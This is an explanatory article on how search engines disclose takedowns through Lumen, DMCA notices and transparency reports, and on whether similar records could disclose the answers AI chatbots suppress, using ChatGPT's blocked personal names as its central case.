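# Search takedown transparency as a model for disclosing what AI systems suppress

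## Search takedown notices and suppressed AI answers

Search takedown transparency is the practice of publicly disclosing what search engines have removed from their results. A removal usually begins with a takedown notice, a demand that a company remove content or stop linking to it on legal grounds such as copyright, defamation or privacy. The search engine commonly responds by delisting the page, which means dropping the link from its results while the page stays online.

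Search companies disclose takedowns in three ways. A notice on the results page tells the user that something is missing. Companies also voluntarily send copies of many demands to Lumen, a public research database. Lumen began as Chilling Effects, and according to doc.surf's *Jonathan Zittrain*, Google sends its users there when it has altered results at a national government's request. Finally, companies publish transparency reports with periodic totals of the demands they received and the content they removed. The totals can be large. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, people in Europe have had a "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask a search engine to delist inaccurate or irrelevant results for their own name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that people ask Google to delist an average of 47,000 web addresses a month on this ground, and that private individuals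 make 84% of the requests.

AI chatbot companies also withhold information from their users. Output suppression is any measure that stops an AI system from giving all or part of an answer it could otherwise produce, and it usually leaves no public record comparable to search takedown notices. One of the best-documented cases was discovered by accident around the start of December 2024, when users noticed that a handful of personal names made OpenAI's ChatGPT break off its answers.

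### The blocked names

The names that stopped ChatGPT were David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, Guido Scorza and David Faber. In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter found that entering any one of three of these names, even midway through a conversation, produced the words "I'm unable to produce a response" and an error message, and then ended the chat. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, described his own case in *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks*, published in The Atlantic on December 17, 2024 and reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute he co-founded. ChatGPT's answer would stop mid-sentence or even mid-word. When he asked who had founded the center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed, it started again and then halted.

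Some of the six had an obvious reason to be on such a list. ChatGPT had falsely named Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal where he was the whistleblower, and he threatened to sue. Binns and Edwards (2024) note in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that he apparently dropped the suit in February 2024. His name still triggered the error ten months later. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests that OpenAI stop using his personal data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* remarked that nobody seemed to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list, and guessed that he had also made a privacy request.

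OpenAI told Zittrain that ChatGPT treats a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations, which are fabrications that a model presents as fact. It did this with a patch from early 2023 that had remained largely unmodified, and the company said that something more refined was on its to-do list. It would discuss no individual case with Zittrain except his own. He had never complained, but someone at OpenAI had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023, seen fabrications in the output and added him to the list. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), OpenAI says that a tool flagged David Mayer's name for privacy protection by mistake. The company would not say which David Mayer, if any, the flag referred to.

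OpenAI has explained two of the six cases, and according to the company, neither began with a valid request from the person named. The explanations for the other four are inferred from press coverage. Users speculated where OpenAI gave no reasons. 404 Media counted five threads about Mayer on a single conspiracy forum, many of them about an heir to the Rothschild banking family. The reporter also checked whether the errors were connected to The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Zittrain and Turley, but the names of other writers in the suit produced no error.

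After the Mayer block was lifted, The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to give the name. ChatGPT replied that it was not sure and that it could normally mention any name. A language model cannot detect a filter applied to its output, so its answer is of very little use as disclosure.

OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still produced the error. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a group that campaigns against what it sees as the censorship of conservatives, ran the last dated test on April 25, 2025. It repeatedly asked ChatGPT who Turley was and got the same message each time. The group read this as political bias, since ChatGPT answered readily about one of Turley's opponents. The fabricated accusation is a simpler explanation, but the group's result matches every earlier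 test. That spring, the cartoonist Ted Rall claimed in a column carried by ArcaMax that ChatGPT would not say his name either, and wrote of an "enemies list" at OpenAI. His evidence was a conversation that an unnamed colleague had with ChatGPT. It is not established whether any of these blocks remained at the end of 2026. Without a published list, outsiders can find out only by typing in the names.

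### Where an answer can be suppressed

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, adjusted by training on a very large body of text. Given input text, the model computes a score for every word fragment that might come next, picks one partly at random according to the scores, appends it, and repeats. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, denotes the input as x, the model's internal representation of it (the hidden state) as h(x), and the output scores as l(x). A developer can intervene at any of these stages, or at other points in the software that surrounds the model in a commercial chatbot.

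Companies can suppress answers as early as training. After training a model on general text, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. For dangerous requests, Zittrain writes, specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk get the unreleased model to produce answers they consider unsafe, then write safer ones, which the model learns to give to a range of similar questions. A company could use the same method to steer a model away from particular people, although Binns and Edwards expect that this would seriously damage its usefulness for ordinary tasks. This kind of suppression changes how the model tends to answer, so it doesn't happen at a particular moment in a conversation, and no separate program runs that could record it in a log.

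The system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator adds to every user's prompt and that users normally do not see. It might tell the model to say nothing defamatory, or even include a list of people who have asked for erasure. The operator may not be the company that built the model. Microsoft, for instance, may write the instructions when it uses OpenAI's technology in Bing. OpenAI could then publish everything it had done and still leave out part of what shaped the answer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such instructions generally imprecise; they may or may not work.

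An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and can stop it before or while the user sees it. The simplest filters look for an exact string, while more elaborate ones are trained models that judge whether a text falls into a forbidden class. The blocked names seem to be caught by the simple kind. Zittrain observed that the text cut off at inconsistent points, sometimes just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it, which suggests that the check runs alongside the model and slightly out of step with it. Developers may do this for speed, because holding back every answer until a check had finished would slow down a service whose answers are mostly harmless. They can also filter the input, so that a forbidden prompt never reaches the model, which would also fit 404 Media's finding that a name in the prompt was enough to trigger the block.

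Finally, rerouting sends the user's request to a different model. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had released its Claude Fable 5 model with a safeguard that does this when it detects possible misuse. The user still gets an answer, but the other model may be less able to give a good one.

The name filter is the crudest of these mechanisms and the one users could see, because an abrupt error message shows that something has gone wrong. Fine-tuning, a hidden instruction or a substitute model can produce smooth, complete prose that users cannot distinguish from an unsuppressed answer, which is called silent suppression. The first reply Zittrain received about the founders of his centre may have been an example. It listed only two people, and nothing in it showed whether the third name was missing by design or by chance.

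### Suppressing an output and removing information

None of these measures deletes anything the model has learned. Bogen and colleagues argue that public debate, and much technical work, uses the term "machine unlearning" for both the targeted removal of certain training data's effect on the model and the targeted suppression of certain content in its outputs. The aim of removal came from data protection law, in particular Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company could comply by destroying the whole model, but that would be an extreme response to one person's request, so researchers looked for something narrower.

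Removal is hard because nobody can find one person's record among a model's parameters and delete it, as they could in a database. The dependable method is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Researchers have devised cheaper procedures, but most suit older kinds of machine learning or require the developer to have planned for deletion before training. Suppression costs much less. It makes an unwanted output less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce it.

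Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A company might remove every document containing a certain telephone number, retrain, and find that the model still generates the number because it has learned from other data what telephone numbers look like. It might delete all of a patient's records and still have a model that guesses the patient's illness correctly from similar people's records and the details a user types in. A filter can also work perfectly while the information remains in the model's parameters. The filter itself needs some information about what it blocks. A list of blocked names contains those names, and Bogen and colleagues point out that some part of a system must be able to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him.

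Binns and Edwards call system prompts, fine-tuning and name filters "surface-level" measures that leave the information about real people untouched. One complainant, Alexander Hanff, has demanded that OpenAI delete its GPT models because filters do not satisfy his right to erasure. Binns and Edwards are a little more hopeful about the alternatives than Bogen and colleagues. They cite experiments in which researchers traced single facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to particular computations inside a model and edited them there. They concede that such edits can reduce performance elsewhere, and that nobody knows whether the technique would scale to the number of people who might ask. For comparison, they cite Google's figure of about 3 million right-to-be-forgotten requests in five years.

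Scorza asked for his data to be deleted but, as far as outsiders can tell, he got only a block on his name. A company that reports such a case as a "removal" tells the public something false, even if the person is content with the result.

*Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes delisting as a compromise that leaves information "available but inaccessible", and observes that blocking a chatbot's output follows the same pattern. The parallel is fair but limited. A researcher who has a delisted page's web address can still open the page and judge whether the removal was right, whereas information in a model's parameters has no address at which anyone could inspect it.

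Delisting is also narrower than the ChatGPT filter. Under the right to be forgotten, a person asks Google to remove specific web addresses, and only from searches that contain that person's name. The ChatGPT filter suppressed the name itself in every conversation, whatever the subject, and for everyone who has that name. It blocked the invented accusation against Turley, but also answers that named him when discussing his books, his columns and his work as a lawyer. This is over-blocking, the suppression of answers that the underlying rule or law did not require anyone to suppress. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that a system's error could send a person "into the Internet abyss with little recourse or response". He told 404 Media that nobody from OpenAI had ever contacted him.

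### Zittrain's argument for disclosure

Zittrain treats his missing name as a small and unusually visible example of the many ways companies shape what their language models say. He argues that because the models are unpredictable, only a coarse filter can reliably cut out a given word, yet companies still shape the models' output effectively. Some acknowledge this in brief model cards, the summary documents that accompany a release, but they do not disclose the individual interventions, including extensive fine-tuning and most system prompts. Zittrain thinks they should, because these interventions can embody "social and moral judgments rather than simple technical ones".

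Zittrain gives the example of asking a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all gave him straightforward accounts of the massacre. His complaint is that users cannot tell whether the company left the model's output unrefined, corrected it for accuracy, or changed it under pressure from the Chinese government. That would be true even if every company behaved well.

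Zittrain also cites a case from 2004, when Google declined to change its results after a search for "Jew" returned an antisemitic site first. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported Google because the ranking was automatic and nobody had chosen it. That defence has weakened as search engines have begun to write summaries and chatbots have begun to talk like companions. People now rely more on the answers, so pressure to correct them has grown. For Zittrain, how much this matters depends on how many models people use. If two or three models end up handling most conversations, the public needs a say in how companies shape the answers, and "an independent record of the choices being made". If there are many models, a bad answer is harder to correct everywhere but carries less authority.

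He offers Lumen as a precedent. It has long recorded, in near real time, changes to Google Search that result from legal demands over copyright and some other matters. He notes that Lumen does not yet cover privacy removals, because of the complications they involve, and that companies would need safeguards alongside disclosure to stop adversaries from exploiting what they learned. He says such safeguards exist but does not describe them. Lumen belongs to the centre he helped to found.

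Lumen is a rather poor precedent for Zittrain's own case. It collects demands, and Zittrain never made one; an employee's spot check put him on the list. Mayer's name got there through a faulty tool. Scorza's request concerned personal data, the category Lumen leaves out. Turley says he brought no lawsuit, and nobody knows how Faber's name was added. Of the six, only Hood, who threatened a defamation suit, closely resembles the usual entry in a database of legal demands. A faithful copy of Lumen for chatbots might have missed most of the list that prompted the proposal. Zittrain's proposal is broader than his example, since a record of choices would have to include those a company makes unprompted, in the form of suppression rules, standing instructions or filter entries that nobody outside the company has seen.

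How far the search practices can carry over to AI is thus an open question. To answer it, anyone who designs or judges an AI disclosure scheme must decide which suppressions to record, what to tell the user when one happens, and which parts of the record to share with the public, researchers and regulators. The disclosures must not expose the people whose privacy the suppression was meant to protect, or show people how to get around the safeguards meant to stop them. Someone outside the company must also be able to check that what it discloses is true.

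## How search engines disclose removals and what the records have revealed

Google discloses more about copyright removals than about any other kind. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, shields an online service from damages over infringing material if it removes the material or disables access to it after receiving a takedown notice in the proper form. Google accepts these notices from copyright owners in any country, so the American procedure also governs whether people can find a page published in London or Helsinki. Google is also the largest contributor to the Lumen database. A single copyright demand can therefore leave traces on the results page, in Lumen and in Google's published totals.

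### The path of one copyright demand

On March 25, 2026, Press Gazette, a British news site about journalism, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a UK marketing company. Clickout had bought news websites and exploited their reputation with Google to promote online casinos. Within five days, the article had disappeared from Google's results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, traced the disappearance to a copyright demand.

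Nearly all such demands reach Google through a web form. The sender describes the copyrighted work and lists the web addresses (URLs) that allegedly infringe it. According to Google, the sender must affirm under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner, but for the claim of infringement they need only state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The sender in this case wrote that Press Gazette had copied "our entire content word for word". The supposed original was a 2024 article on a similar topic in The Verge, an American technology site, and The Verge had not sent the demand.

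Google says its teams then check each notice for completeness and other problems before delisting anything. They may refuse if the sender has explained too little, they cannot find the work on the page, the copying appears to be fair use, or somebody seems to be misusing the procedure. Google's examples of refusals include a driving school that wanted a competitor's home page delisted for copying its alphabetical list of towns, and a woman who claimed copyright in her own name to hide court proceedings. But Google concedes that it cannot always verify a request. Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* points out that the law does not require Google to decide whether the copyright claim is valid.

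Google takes about six hours to process the average demand. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* calculates that copyright owners reported close to 10,000 URLs a minute in 2025, and infers that software approves most removals unless something is clearly wrong. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, cites research that puts Google's human reviewers at 100 and the requests it receives at more than a million a day. If people decided every request, each reviewer would have to handle more than 10,000 a day. Neither figure comes from Google, but they make it easier to understand how a demand got through despite an obvious mismatch between the two articles.

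After Google accepted the demand, a search for the exact headline no longer returned the article. Google tries to notify site owners when it removes their pages from search results, but it can generally reach only those who have registered with Search Console, its service for site owners. Waugh reports that Press Gazette received no notification and heard about the removal from search specialists who were following the story.

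The website owners Google does notify get a fairly detailed message. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British think tank, published the one it received about one of its articles. Google listed the URL it had removed, explained how to file a counter-notice, and linked to a copy of the demand at Lumen, though it warned that the copy might take several weeks to appear. Lumen lists the number in that link, 15710816, as a placeholder for notices that are not yet available. An owner deciding whether to object could therefore be unable to read the demand through the link.

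Google notifies searchers of removals in a line at the bottom of the affected results page. For the Press Gazette headline, Google cited the DMCA, reported that two results had been removed, and linked to two complaints at Lumen. Search Engine Journal remarks that users notice the gap only if they read that far down. For European privacy removals, Google uses a vaguer line saying that some results "may have been removed", which is reproduced in Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024).

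Lumen's copy of the demand gave Ponsford most of what he needed. It identified the sender only as the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity, but it included the full accusation and the web address of the supposed original, so anyone could compare the two articles and see that one was not a copy of the other.

A site owner can answer a demand with a counter-notice. The service must then wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring the page, which gives the complainant time to sue. Press Gazette's article returned to the results sooner, on March 31, after the publication asked Google for comment. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* reports that Google also restored a second article on the company, a follow-up by Search Engine Land, another trade publication, that had been removed after a similar complaint.

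Google's transparency report keeps running totals of the URLs reported in copyright removal requests, the domains they belong to, the copyright owners, and the "reporting organizations" that send requests for those owners. The underlying data also show whether Google removed each URL, found that it was not in the index, found that somebody had already reported it, or took no action. None of these outcomes marks a removal as mistaken. The totals leave out requests sent by fax or mail and requests about other Google products, but Google says they cover more than 95% of the copyright requests it has received for Search since July 2011.

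### What a Lumen entry contains

A Lumen entry is a structured record, and the sample in Lumen's *Researchers*, a guide to the database, shows how much a single demand can hold. In it a fictional "Joe Lawyer" asks Google to remove three links to a Lion King video. These are the main fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Sender | The person or company that sent the demand |
| Principal | The person or company whose rights are at stake, if an agent or lawyer sent the demand for them |
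| Recipient | The company that the sender asked to remove the material |
| Submitter | Whoever gave Lumen the copy, usually the recipient |
| Dates | When the sender sent the demand and when the recipient received it |
| Jurisdictions | The countries concerned, in the sample the US and Canada |
| Topics | The kind of claim, such as copyright or defamation |
| Works | A description of the protected work and the URLs of the original |
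| URLs complained of | Every page that the sender wants removed |
| Explanation and attachments | The sender's reasons, and documents such as a court order |
| Action taken | What the recipient did, in the sample "Partial" |

Lumen lists a notice's sender separately from its principal, the party the notice was sent for, because large copyright owners often hire agencies to send notices. Without the principal field, the records would not show which publishers were behind an agency's millions of demands. Lumen also lists the submitter in a separate field, because it knows only what the submitter chose to share. The submitter assigns each notice a single category. A court order about defamation might be filed under court orders or under defamation, so a researcher who counts defamation notices by category alone will miss some.

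The two most important of these fields are the location of the material and the identity of the complainant. Lumen holds that a copyright notice without them is "meaningless from a public transparency or research perspective" and gives no insight into possible misuse. Without the URL, the Press Gazette entry would have recorded only that some private entity had accused some website of copying, and nobody could have tested the accusation. The complainant's name lets readers ask who gains from the removal and what else the same party has tried to remove. The Press Gazette entry was weak on this point because "US Hub" identifies nobody. Lumen does remove other personal details, and Google withholds the names of most people who complain of defamation, so the principle applies most fully to copyright.

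The "action taken" field is the least reliable because only some companies fill it in. Google sends Lumen copies of the demands it receives whether or not it complies, so an entry proves only that somebody made a demand, not that Google removed anything. According to Lumen's *About Us*, the project cannot judge whether a claim is valid or even authenticate the notice. To find out whether a page has disappeared, a reader has to search for it or look for the line about removals at the bottom of the results.

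Refused demands still belong in the record. An attempt to suppress a news story is of public interest even if it fails, and a researcher who sees only the successful demands cannot tell how strict the reviewer was. But the number of entries should not be read as the number of removals. An AI company's record would need a compulsory field for the outcome because outsiders often cannot recognise a suppressed answer, whereas anyone can check whether a link appears in a search.

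### Chilling Effects and the growth of the record

Lumen began as a response to a problem Zittrain was teaching about in 1998. Companies were deleting material after receiving legal letters, and almost none of these disputes reached a judge, so they left no public trace. "If there's no court case, there's no means of tracking that effect," he told Harvard Law School. The school's history of the project traces the idea to a conversation between him and Wendy Seltzer, a student in his course. Seltzer returned to Harvard as a fellow in 2002, taught herself to program, and built Chilling Effects, a website with annotated legal demands and explanations of the recipients' rights.

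Google began sending takedown demands to Chilling Effects in 2002, after it was widely criticized for complying with one from the Church of Scientology. The church had used the DMCA to demand that Google delist pages from a website critical of it. Wikipedia's *Lumen (website)* cites reports from April 2002 on Google's decision to share the demands. Seltzer credits two lawyers, Laura Quilter and Jennifer Urban, with connecting Google to the project. Google's disclosure was voluntary, and in the United States it still is. The project changed its name to Lumen in 2015, partly because the old name implied that the demands were usually illegitimate.

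The Lumen database had about 12 million notices in the summer of 2019 and more than 18 million at the end of 2021. By mid-2025 it had about 43 million, which referred to almost 10 billion URLs, and was receiving more than 200,000 a week, according to *Lumen*, a guide by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. The database grew this much even though several contributors, including Twitter and YouTube, had stopped sending copies of notices.

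According to TorrentFreak, copyright owners reported more than 5 billion URLs to Google Search in 2025, bringing Google's total since the count began to 15.8 billion. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar reports that the full data set, which he downloaded on November 30, 2026, listed 21.3 billion URLs, including 5.25 billion received in 2026. The total in Google's public report had remained at 17.9 billion since early May, and Google did not answer his requests for an explanation.

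These are counts of reported URLs, and a single request can list thousands. The 3.4 billion URLs missing from the public report came in 11.9 million requests, or roughly 290 each. A few senders account for most of the volume. Link-Busters, an agency that works for book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion URLs in 2025, well over half the year's total. TorrentFreak considers the agency's reports fairly accurate because they concentrate on pirate libraries.

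The totals also don't measure what searchers have lost. Google removed about 54% of the URLs reported in 2025. Another 35% were not in its index, 8% were repeats, and Google declined to act on about 3%. By November 2026 the share outside the index had risen to 54%, largely because Aylo, which owns Pornhub, reported 130 million URLs that month. Google accepts these requests and blocks the URLs in advance, so the pages won't appear in results if its software finds them later. These blocks resemble an AI company's suppression rules because they exist before anyone asks for the material and may never affect a search. Google does report these URLs separately from the ones it removed.

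### What researchers found in the notices

A line at the foot of a search results page disclosing a removal can be enough to start an investigation. The think tank Tax Policy Associates searched for the name of an English solicitor together with "striking off", the term for expulsion from the profession. A line below the results said that Google had removed two of them under the DMCA. Its link led to a fraudulent takedown notice against a news article about the solicitor, worded differently from one the think tank had already seen. Without that line, someone who suspected that a result was missing would have had no way to find the article or the takedown notice.

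In 2020 The Wall Street Journal worked with Lumen to search its database of copyright notices for false demands on a much larger scale, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020). Harvard Law School reports that the search found hundreds of cases of one type of fraud. The fraudster copies the article they want to hide, publishes the copy on another site with a false earlier date, and then files a notice claiming that the copy is the original. A reviewer who compares the two pages sees matching text and an earlier date on the copy.

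In one case, somebody took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and filled it with backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged links to organised crime. They then used those posts to attack a genuine investigation published in Ukraine. After the Journal shared its findings, Google restored 52,000 links.

To expose this fraud, an investigator needs the URLs of both the page named in the complaint and the supposed original. The dates in the notice help establish the order of events, but the date on the fake page is false, so the investigator also needs independent evidence of when that page first appeared. If Lumen had recorded only that a page was subject to a copyright claim, the fraud would have been undetectable.

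Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, used the same method in 2022 in *Over Thirty Thousand DMCA Notices Reveal an Organized Attempt to Abuse Copyright Law*. Researchers can detect a campaign of that size from repetition across notices, but only if the record keeps each notice's text and sender in a form that software can search. Lumen has since described what it believes to be a coordinated and possibly automated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian. *Whitewashing the web*, from the European Digital Media Observatory, found a similar pattern in Malta, where complaints targeted articles about the former head of Vitals Global Healthcare. Every complaint claimed that established news outlets had plagiarised the complainant.

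Some bad removals involve no fraud. Lumen also describes an ordinary notice from a performer on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for adult content, that caused Google to delist unrelated pages about science and the environment. Nobody seems to have intended this, so the case is closer to the block on David Mayer's name, which OpenAI attributed to a faulty tool. The Google error came to light because the notice listed the pages' addresses.

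Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, used data from Lumen to examine court orders that people had submitted to Google in support of removal (Lumen, 2019). According to Harvard Law School, there were about 700 orders over four years. Nearly 200 were highly suspect, and he confirmed 80 as forgeries. Some forgers had used image-editing software to change the names on genuine documents. The Texas attorney general later prosecuted a company that had built its whole business on fake orders.

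Volokh needed the documents because a researcher can compare a real order with the copy in the issuing court's files. If Google had told Lumen only that it had received a court order, the forgeries would have looked the same as real orders. Likewise, if an AI company published the legal basis for each suppression rule but withheld the supporting documents, outsiders could not tell which rules rested on forgeries. At least 80 of the 700 orders in this set, or about 11%, were fake, although that rate describes orders sent to Google, not court orders in general.

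The essential facts about a government demand are who made it and what they wanted removed. In 2021 the journalist Aroon Deep used Lumen to show, in the Indian technology policy publication Medianama, that the Indian government had asked for the removal of tweets critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's handling of the COVID-19 crisis. There were hundreds of these tweets, according to Harvard Law School. In January 2023 another notice revealed an order from India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting to block 50 tweets about a BBC documentary on Modi. According to Lumen, members of parliament and journalists were among those who wrote the tweets, and Twitter withheld the tweets in India.

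Statistics could not have supported either story. A transparency report giving India's total for the year would have counted these demands without showing that the government was targeting critics of its own leader. Twitter, rather than the Indian government, published the orders, and it paused its contributions on April 15, 2023, less than three months after the BBC order.

All these investigations started with something suspicious, so they show that abuse happens but not how often. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield drew a random sample from about 108 million requests that Lumen had received over six months, nearly all of them for Google Search. They compared the work named in each sampled request with the material it targeted. In about one request in 25, the two clearly did not match. Nearly a third of the requests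 had some feature that cast doubt on their validity.

The two figures should not be merged, because a mismatch is an error, while a doubtful feature, such as a possible fair use, may turn out to be harmless on a closer look. The sample is also from 2013, long before Link-Busters and Aylo changed the mix of senders. But the design is still the right one for measuring error. It depends on researchers being able to sample from all the demands received, including those nobody had complained about, and on each entry describing the protected work precisely enough to compare with its target. Google lists examples of abusive demands but does not publish how common they are.

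### False demands in 2026

In June 2026, Google removed a second Press Gazette article from its search results after a copyright claim. The article reported that Clickout had bought three British sports sites and introduced AI-generated reporters whose stories were full of errors. Ponsford reported in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (2026) that the Lumen entry named "DRF Corp" as the complainant and an unrelated, month-old Reddit post about casinos as the original work. Google restored the article on July 2, two days after Press Gazette published its account of the removal.

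The two complaints against Press Gazette had different sender names and different supposed originals, but both accused the site of "copying our entire content word for word, including all images", and much of the surrounding sentence is also the same. One person may have written both, or two people may have used the same template, and the record does not show which. Because Lumen keeps the text of the complaints as well as the names, readers can connect two demands that would look unrelated from the names alone. Nobody has established who was behind either complaint, and the fact that both targeted articles were about Clickout does not prove that the company was involved.

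The sender's name also made it possible to link requests from the same sender. Waugh reports that DRF Corporation had filed more than 10,000 takedown requests. The name may well be invented, since anyone can submit the form without proving their identity, but even a false name links the requests made under it as long as the sender keeps using it.

Other publishers have waited much longer than Press Gazette did. Helsinki Times (2026), an English-language newspaper in Finland, wrote in October that false claims had kept articles from its own and affiliated sites out of Google for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. This is the newspaper's own account, but the delay is plausible. Search Engine Journal suggests that a publication's reach may affect how quickly Google reviews a removal, and few site owners can turn their own case into a news story. Search Engine Roundtable, which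 covers the search industry, says it sees complaints about false notices every day.

The line on the results page may also have become less informative. The wording that Ponsford quoted in June and Helsinki Times quoted in October says that Google has removed results after a DMCA complaint but does not give the number removed. Neither quotation includes a link to Lumen, though both may be incomplete.

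Abuse persists because it is cheap and seldom punished. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) blames a legal structure that rewards quick removal over accuracy. Waugh found freelancers offering to file takedown notices for as little as 20 euros each. Google did sue over abusive notices in 2023. It defends the system by saying that the "vast majority" of its DMCA removals come from senders with a record of valid demands. This is plausible given Link-Busters' share of the total, but it offers newspapers little reassurance, because a few thousand false demands against journalism would barely affect the overall proportion among billions of links to pirated books.

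Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, who has worked with Nicaraguan journalists targeted in this way, told Waugh that a fairer system should start with every platform indexing the demands it receives, as Google does. Meta shares some government and court orders with Lumen, but not the copyright demands it receives. Radsch gave the example of Sahara Reporters, a news site that had material taken offline and could not work out who had complained. She also wants the penalties for false claims enforced, and could find no case of anyone using them against a person who targeted journalists.

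## Deciding which AI suppressions to disclose

Google can send Lumen a copy of a takedown notice because someone outside the company has written one, with a date and the addresses of the pages it covers. No such notice exists for most AI suppression. An AI company usually acts on its own policy, and the answers it suppresses have no fixed address because they don't exist until a user asks for them. A delisting also stays in force, while a filter may block an answer one day and allow a similar one the next, depending on how the user words the question and on randomness in the model's output.

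When an AI system makes a false claim, there may be no page to delist. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, which had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court found that the software had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the linked pages made the accusation. Delisting therefore could not have helped the publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results. Google has said it will appeal.

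A false statement can also disappear without anyone suppressing it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 falsely described Lemley as liable for misappropriating trade secrets, while the GPT-4 version did not. If OpenAI had blocked that statement, the block could have stayed in place after a newer model made it unnecessary. This may have happened with the filter on people's names, which dates from early 2023.

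The search model mainly covers removals demanded by someone outside the company. Search engines also suppress a great deal without itemising it. They demote pages as spam and filter out explicit images under their own policies, which they publish in general terms, and they don't add a notice to the results for each page they demote. In the essay that the Berkman Klein Center reprinted, Zittrain adds the example of knowledge panels, the short written summaries that have appeared beside Google's links for more than a decade. Google decides what goes into them and doesn't list what it leaves out.

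An AI company that published every removal demand it received would match Google's practice but still leave most of its suppression undisclosed. Asking it to disclose more requires a separate justification. The best one is that users have more trouble detecting suppression in a chatbot than in a search engine. A searcher who suspects a demotion can compare the results with another search engine's. A chatbot user can try a second chatbot, but chatbots often answer differently for reasons other than suppression, so a difference is only weak evidence of it.

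### Four questions for sorting a suppression

Designers of a disclosure scheme can sort suppressions by who requested them, where they act, whether the user can see them and what they target. These factors determine what the company can record and how much of that record it can safely publish.

A suppression may start with a request from a court or government, a request from a private complainant, or the company's own decision. If an outsider asked, the company has a document that it can copy to a public database, as Google does. If the company acted on its own, the record has to contain the rule and the company's reason for it. The same filter stopped ChatGPT from naming Hood and Zittrain, but only Hood had threatened to sue, and a user who got the error message could not have told the two cases apart. An official's informal request should count as a government request even if no order follows,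 because otherwise governments could keep requests out of the record by making them over the phone. If a company blocks something because it fears a lawsuit, the company should record the block as its own decision.

A company can count how often a filter or a program that reroutes requests suppresses something, because the software can log each occasion. Training leaves no such log, so the company can disclose what it trained the model to avoid but can only estimate from tests how many answers the training has changed.

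A company's own record matters most for suppression that users can't see. People who see an error message can compare their experiences and call a journalist, which is how the blocked names became known, but nobody complains about an omission they can't see. Silent suppression is also the easiest kind for a company to leave out of its record.

An AI suppression may target a person, a work, a topic or a dangerous capability, such as making a weapon. Disclosing a rule about a person may repeat the accusation that the company meant to suppress, and disclosing the details of a rule about a capability may help someone get around the safeguard. Rules about works and topics seldom raise either problem, so a company should publish them in full unless it can give a specific reason for withholding one.

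### Hard and soft censorship

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured how much suppression outsiders can see. They call explicit refusals "hard censorship" and the selective omission or downplaying of important facts "soft censorship". They don't use "censorship" to imply intent, because an outsider can seldom establish why a model refuses or omits something.

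The researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, DeepSeek V2.5, Mistral Large and YandexGPT. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3%, or about 5,200, were refusals. Another 8.8% did not match the person's Wikipedia page, and the researchers set them aside as hallucinations. The models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe today's chatbots, but the method can be repeated on newer ones.

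The researchers distinguished three forms of refusal. An error refusal is an error message in place of an answer. A canned refusal is a stock text, which they recognised because the same words came back for different requests. The model composes all other refusals itself, and the researchers used a second language model to identify these generated refusals. They assume that error and canned refusals come from a separate filter and that generated refusals come from fine-tuning. If they are right, an outsider can roughly tell from the form of a refusal where the suppression acts. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT used canned refusals, as the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan occasionally did.

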